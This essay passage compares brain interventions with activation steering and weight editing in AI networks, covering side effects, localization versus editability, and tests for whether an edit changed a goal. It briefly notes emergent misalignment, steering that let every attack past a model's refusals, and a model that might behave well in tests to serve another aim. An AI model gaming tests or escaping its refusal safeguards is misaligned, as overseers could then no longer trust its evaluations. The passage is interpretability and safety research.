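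But researchers can look for side effects far more widely in networks than in patients, and without waiting for a patient to develop a problem such as gambling. DOMINION examined 3,090 people for four disorders, years after the drugs came into use. Ong and colleagues checked each model for 67 behaviors before anyone relied on the steering. Researchers can also run edited and unedited copies of the same model side by side.

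Researchers can also forecast some side effects without making the intervention at all. Ong and colleagues used 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers per model to learn how activations change between the layer where they steer and a later one. Call this transformation W. They also learned a direction r that indicates how strongly each behavior is present at the later layer. For a steering direction v, the forecast is

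(Wv)·r

Because v and r play different roles, the forecast for the effect of A on B can differ from the forecast for the effect of B on A. Among the 10% of side effects forecast to be strongest, the method correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

Its ranking of side effects was less accurate, correlating with the measured ranking at between 0.27 and 0.39. Knowing which behaviors are easy to disturb was a better way to find the largest effects, but that requires earlier steering experiments. The effects of fine-tuning are also somewhat predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would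 be afterward.

Doctors have much less information for predicting who will develop an impulse-control disorder. *Dopamine genetic risk score predicts impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease* compared 56 patients on agonists who had such behaviors with 90 who did not. The two groups' average genetic scores were almost identical, at 2.39 and 2.44. Low scores were linked to the behaviors in a model that also included treatment length and symptom severity, but the evidence was fairly weak.

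Even the broadest test of a network covers only the behaviors that someone thought to include. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a model trained on code because they asked it about subjects other than code. A test of its programming alone would have missed the problem.

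## Whether the intervention hits the goal

An intervention can stop an animal or a network from pursuing something without changing its goal. A rat that suddenly can't see may stop walking to its feeder even though it is still hungry. Target specificity is the degree to which an intervention acts on the goal rather than on something else the behavior depends on. Researchers can misjudge it even when they know exactly which neurons or numbers they changed.

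### Four claims about a part

When researchers report that they have found a goal in some part of a brain or network, they may mean any of four things:

1. The part carries information about the goal.
2. The behavior depends on the part.
3. The part determines which outcome the system pursues.
4. The part is the best place to edit.

Each claim can be true while the next is false. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, carry information about how valuable a reward is. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off the middle part of this region while rats chose between rewards, and the rats' choices did not change. They had earlier found the same for the outer part. The inactivation did work, because it disrupted the same rats' behavior in a task where each reward requires more effort than the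 last.

Neuroscientists still disagree about the orbitofrontal cortex's role in economic choice. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* treats its neurons as the building blocks of a decision circuit, partly because electrically stimulating the region can bias choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that lesions and inactivation have given conflicting results, and that several other regions also carry value signals. If one of these regions is lost, the others may compensate.

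Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a similar gap in Gemma, a small language model from Google. People tend to take more risks after a loss on paper than after a loss they have locked in. Gemma's activations carried information about whether a loss or gain in the prompt was locked in, and a direction built from 756 pairs of prompts also separated locked-in outcomes from paper ones in new prompts. But steering along that direction left the median bet unchanged at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whichever way they steered. This is weaker evidence than the rat experiment, because the direction may just have been a poor way to change what the model represents. When Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each case, strong steering raised the share it labeled as locked in only from 14% to 20%.

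A behavior can also depend on a part of the system that does not determine which outcome it pursues. In *Locomotor- and Reward-Enhancing Effects of Cocaine Are Differentially Regulated by Chemogenetic Stimulation*, researchers inhibited dopamine neurons in mice. The mice drank about as much as before and still preferred sweetened milk to water, but worked less for the milk when they had to touch a screen to get it. With only eight mice per group, the experiment could have missed a small change in preference. *Putting desire on a budget* reviews earlier work that shows the same pattern, in which changing dopamine does not change which food animals prefer when the food is free.

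The "value neurons" that Xu and colleagues found are a similar case in a network. Ablating them halved a model's score on a mathematics test, so its reasoning depends on them, but nobody has shown that they determine the model's goal.

Even a part that determines the outcome may be a bad place to intervene. Switching on AgRP neurons makes a mouse eat, but destroying them can starve an adult mouse, so a doctor would not destroy these neurons to make a patient eat a little less. The clearest example in networks involves facts instead of goals. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the layers that carry a fact are not especially good places to change it.

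### Instructive and permissive roles

Researchers studying finches distinguished between permissive regions, which only have to be active, and instructive ones, which supply information that the behavior uses. Silencing either kind disrupts the behavior, and an animal may recover from losing either, so telling them apart takes a further experiment.

Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, developed a three-stage test and tried it on the primary visual cortex. They trained 13 mice to lick on seeing a faint pattern. For six days they used light to silence the region on about a third of the trials. For the next six days they kept it silent throughout each session of about an hour. Then they went back to silencing it on a third of the trials.

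Brief silencing of the visual cortex at first made the mice much worse at seeing faint patterns. During continuous silencing they recovered much of their ability, starting on the first full day. When brief silencing resumed, the deficit came back within the first session. If the visual cortex were only permissive, whatever it supports should have adjusted during continuous silencing, and the deficit should not have returned. It also should not have returned if the mice had permanently relearned the task with another region. Quintana and colleagues conclude that the visual cortex is the default source of the information, and that mice use another source only while it is unavailable.

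The mice did not start every silent session badly, which is evidence against the explanation that another region adjusted during those sessions and the adjustment faded afterward. It is harder to rule out that the mice may have learned to use what was left of the signal, because continuous silencing reduced firing by only 76%. However, mice whose visual cortex the researchers had removed also recovered substantially, which suggests that other regions can at least partly compensate for its loss.

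The second stage would add nothing in a frozen network, because the network does not adjust over time. A researcher can instead replace a part's activations with their average. If the network still produces the behavior, the part is probably permissive in that setting. If replacing them with activations from a run with a different goal makes the network pursue that goal, the part is instructive. The cheese channels in the maze network partly pass this test, since activations from another maze often redirected the mouse.

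### Locating and editing

Hase and colleagues studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, had learned. To locate a fact, they used a method called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy the activations of a few neighboring layers from the clean run into the noisy one and measure how much of the loss they recover:

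(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

If copying brings the probability back to 0.462, the result is 0.461/0.922 = 0.5, so those layers carry enough information to recover half of the lost probability.

They then changed the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for the same fact and layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. At the layer that the editing method normally uses, tracing results and edit success had a slightly negative correlation of −0.13.

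Part of the reason may be that average edit success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods and other aims, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so, which would let an edit in one layer override what the others store.

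Researchers often treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025), which studied truthfulness in a model with 1,024 attention heads. They picked the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple steering edit at these heads made the model more truthful, and the same kind of edit at 16 random heads did much less. On its own, this result would probably lead people to conclude that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads.

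Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both came close to matching fine-tuning across all the heads. Five of 24 single heads they picked at random also worked about as well. If those 24 are typical, around 200 heads in the model would work. None of the five had activations that distinguished true answers from false ones especially well.

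This result covers one trait in one model, and the chosen heads did keep a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, it undermines the usual inference that a successful edit has found the place that normally produces the behavior. A well-trained edit can insert a behavior at places that normally have little to do with it, so its success shows only that the place can influence the behavior.

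A successful intervention also doesn't identify a unique direction. For small changes, steering by αv changes the output by roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how the rest of the network responds. Suppose v has two components and the later layers respond only to the first. Then v = (2, 0) and v = (2, 5) have the same effect, although the cosine of the angle between them is only 0.37. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that behavior alone cannot single out one steering vector. They also made vectors for five traits in two ways, and the two vectors for each trait had similar effects despite pointing in very different directions. That comparison is less convincing than the mathematics, because two vectors that both do very little would also have similar effects.

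### Testing a location before relying on it

More recent work suggests that how a network produces a behavior matters more than where. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied mathematics problems in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and does everything else correctly. In all five models they steered, the preference for the written sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers responsible flipped between 4% and 93% of wrong minus signs in new problems, depending on the model and task.

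Microsoft's Phi-4 had the most consistently late peaks, at 97% and 100% of errors on the two tasks, and the lowest flip rates, at about 4% on both. The researchers had predicted this before they scored the new problems. About 15 of Phi-4's layers push strongly toward the same sign, so removing part of the signal rarely changes the result. "In the last quarter" is a coarse description of a location and hardly varied between models, so a finer map might have predicted more.

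*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares steering refusal at the new output of one layer with steering it in the residual stream. The choice of site made no difference when the researchers used the same direction at their normal strength. The results did depend on where they had measured the direction. In one model, strongly amplifying a direction measured in the residual stream produced incoherent text, and every attack got past the model's refusals.

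*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) compares how a model expresses values by default with how it expresses them when a prompt asks it to. Amplifying neurons common to both kinds of expression made the model express the value more, often strongly, but so did amplifying neurons specific to one kind. Strengthening a value by amplifying a group of neurons therefore does not show that the model normally relies on that group.

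Location still helps narrow the search. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) reports that the early layers of a Llama model carried little information about values, while edits to the last layers often made its writing worse. The researchers therefore edited the middle layers, 11 to 26. They needed the editing results as well, because measuring information about values would not have ruled out the last layers.

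*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes a case where locating a behavior helped. Researchers fine-tuned an AI agent on corrections from an overseer. In a Qwen model, training only the layers they had identified as causing the failures meant adjusting 3.3 million numbers instead of 15 million. The overseer's burden was slightly higher, at 0.225 compared with 0.205, but the training did less damage to behavior that was already good. The researchers wrote down two rules for extending their findings to other model families, and both failed.

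Testing an intervention at low strength may predict its effects better than measuring what the model represents internally. In *Predictive Memory Localization*, Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026) steered models toward or away from particular answers on 3,000 questions. They counted an effect as clean if it moved the intended answer without damaging related knowledge or general ability. Their best direction had a clean effect at some strength in 12.3% of cases, compared with 8.9% for random directions. Measures of how well a direction separated the two answers barely helped predict which cases would work. The response to very weak steering predicted the results of stronger steering much better, with an AUC of about 0.8 in three models.

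One part of a goal can also be easy to edit while another is not. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines a model that updates an internal state step by step. In two versions of the task, researchers could redirect the later steps by editing one or two directions out of 3,584. Cutting a single connection removed 94% of that effect in the first version, but no single component accounted for more than 24% of it in the second. Someone could therefore change the current state in either version, but would find it much harder to stop the model from updating that state in the second.

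### Why did the agent stop?

Suppose a rat or a network always goes to the cheese in a maze, but stops doing so after an intervention. It may no longer want the cheese, no longer recognize it, or no longer expect to reach it. All three look the same in the original maze, but they lead to different behavior when the maze changes.

| Change | No longer wants it | No longer recognizes it | No longer expects to reach it |
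|---|---|---|---|
| Layout: put the cheese beside the agent | Ignores it | Ignores it | Takes it |
| Reward: replace the cheese with another food it likes | Goes to the food | Goes to the food | Stays away |
| Reward: announce the cheese with a familiar sound | Ignores it | Goes to it | Stays away |
| Reward: use cheese to mark where nearby water is | Finds the water | Misses the water | Finds the water |
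| Route: open a short, clear path | Ignores the cheese | Ignores the cheese | Goes to it |

The table assumes that the agent is thirsty and that only one thing has changed. If the agent goes to cheese in a new corner that is just as far away, none of the three explanations is right, and the intervention probably disrupted a habit tied to the old place.

The mice with inhibited dopamine neurons suggest a fourth explanation, which is unwillingness to work. They would probably take cheese beside them but ignore cheese that took work to reach, even if they knew they could get it. An experimenter could distinguish this from low expectations by offering a route that is laborious but certain to succeed.

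All of these tests are possible with rats, but the order matters. The experimenter has to teach the rat the sound and the water signal before the intervention. Each test can also affect the next, because the rat can learn from it and eating the cheese makes the rat less hungry.

Experimenters can use fullness as a test. A monkey that has just eaten a lot of one food normally chooses a different one. *The drive to strive* reports preliminary work on two neighboring areas of the orbitofrontal cortex. Inactivating area 13 while the monkeys ate disrupted this shift, but inactivating it afterward did not. Area 11 showed the opposite pattern. Area 13 therefore seems to matter for updating the food's value, and area 11 for choosing according to that value. An experimenter who saw only the final choice could not tell which function had been disrupted.

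An experimenter can start every test from an identical copy of a network and run thousands of mazes. But some tests may not make sense for a particular network. The maze network never learned to seek another food or respond to a sound, so only the layout and route tests are straightforward. More of the tests work with a language-model agent, because the experimenter can rename the reward, describe a new route or ask the agent to point out the reward.

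*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes some of these tests on an unedited agent that moves through a grid. Rotating or mirroring the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, but adding a key that opened nothing did. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went toward it. The researchers suggest the agent had learned from games and stories that keys are worth having.

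They also decoded the agent's internal map of the grid from its activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right according to this map, so many errors may come from a faulty map rather than a missing goal. But overall, the agent's moves fit the decoded map slightly less well than they fit the real grid. Changing the relevant activations in a single layer had no effect on its moves, so the agent may not use the information in the form the researchers decoded.

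An edit can also change a network's route without changing its goal. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a network that solves puzzles by pushing boxes onto targets. Researchers edited its internal plan to make it follow routes they had chosen. This worked in up to 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for a control edit at the same layer. If an edit to the plan kept the network away from a certain target, the network might appear to have lost the goal of filling that target.

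### Is it enough that the behavior changes?

One could object that none of this matters as long as the behavior changes as intended. Someone who wants an AI agent to stop favoring one supplier may not care whether the edit hit a preference, a memory or a plan. Wang and Veitch's results support this view, since editing random heads worked as well as editing carefully chosen ones.

The objection is right about location but wrong about the goal. Suppose the agent stops choosing the supplier only because it no longer recognizes the supplier's name. The agent will pass every test that uses that name, but will favor the supplier again when it appears under a subsidiary's name. If the edit had removed the preference, the agent would not favor the supplier under either name.

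In the sign experiment, subtracting the "minus" direction in Llama corrected many wrong minus signs. It also broke 131 of 138 correct minus signs on the determinant problems, but none of 72 correct plus signs. Agarwal and colleagues had found a direction for minus signs rather than for mistakes. If they had tested only the model's errors, they would have missed the damage to correct answers, and the edit would have seemed to fix mistakes.

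A developer may not need to know where a goal is in the network, but does need to know whether the edit changed the goal or something else the behavior depends on. The developer can often find out by varying the layout, the reward and the route, without mapping the network. Internal evidence is most useful when behavior is least reliable as evidence of the goal, such as when a model might behave well in a test because doing so serves some other aim.

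### Precision and its limits

Some doubts about whether an intervention on a brain hits its target come from the tools. Electrical current can spread to neighboring cells, and light can silence only some of the intended activity. Lesions can also damage distant regions. When Quintana and colleagues removed the visual cortex of mice, many neurons in the thalamus that connect to it also died, which may be why the mice never fully recovered. None of these problems applies to a network with frozen weights.

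But precise control did not prevent the mistakes in the network experiments, where the "minus" direction was still the wrong target for correcting errors. Finding information in a part still does not show that the behavior uses it, a lost behavior does not show a lost goal, and a successful edit does not show where the goal was. The Transmitter's *Trading places* argues that neuroscientists should treat the network results as a warning about their own methods. If an intervention can point to the wrong part in a system where researchers can check every number, it can also do so in a brain, where they usually can't.
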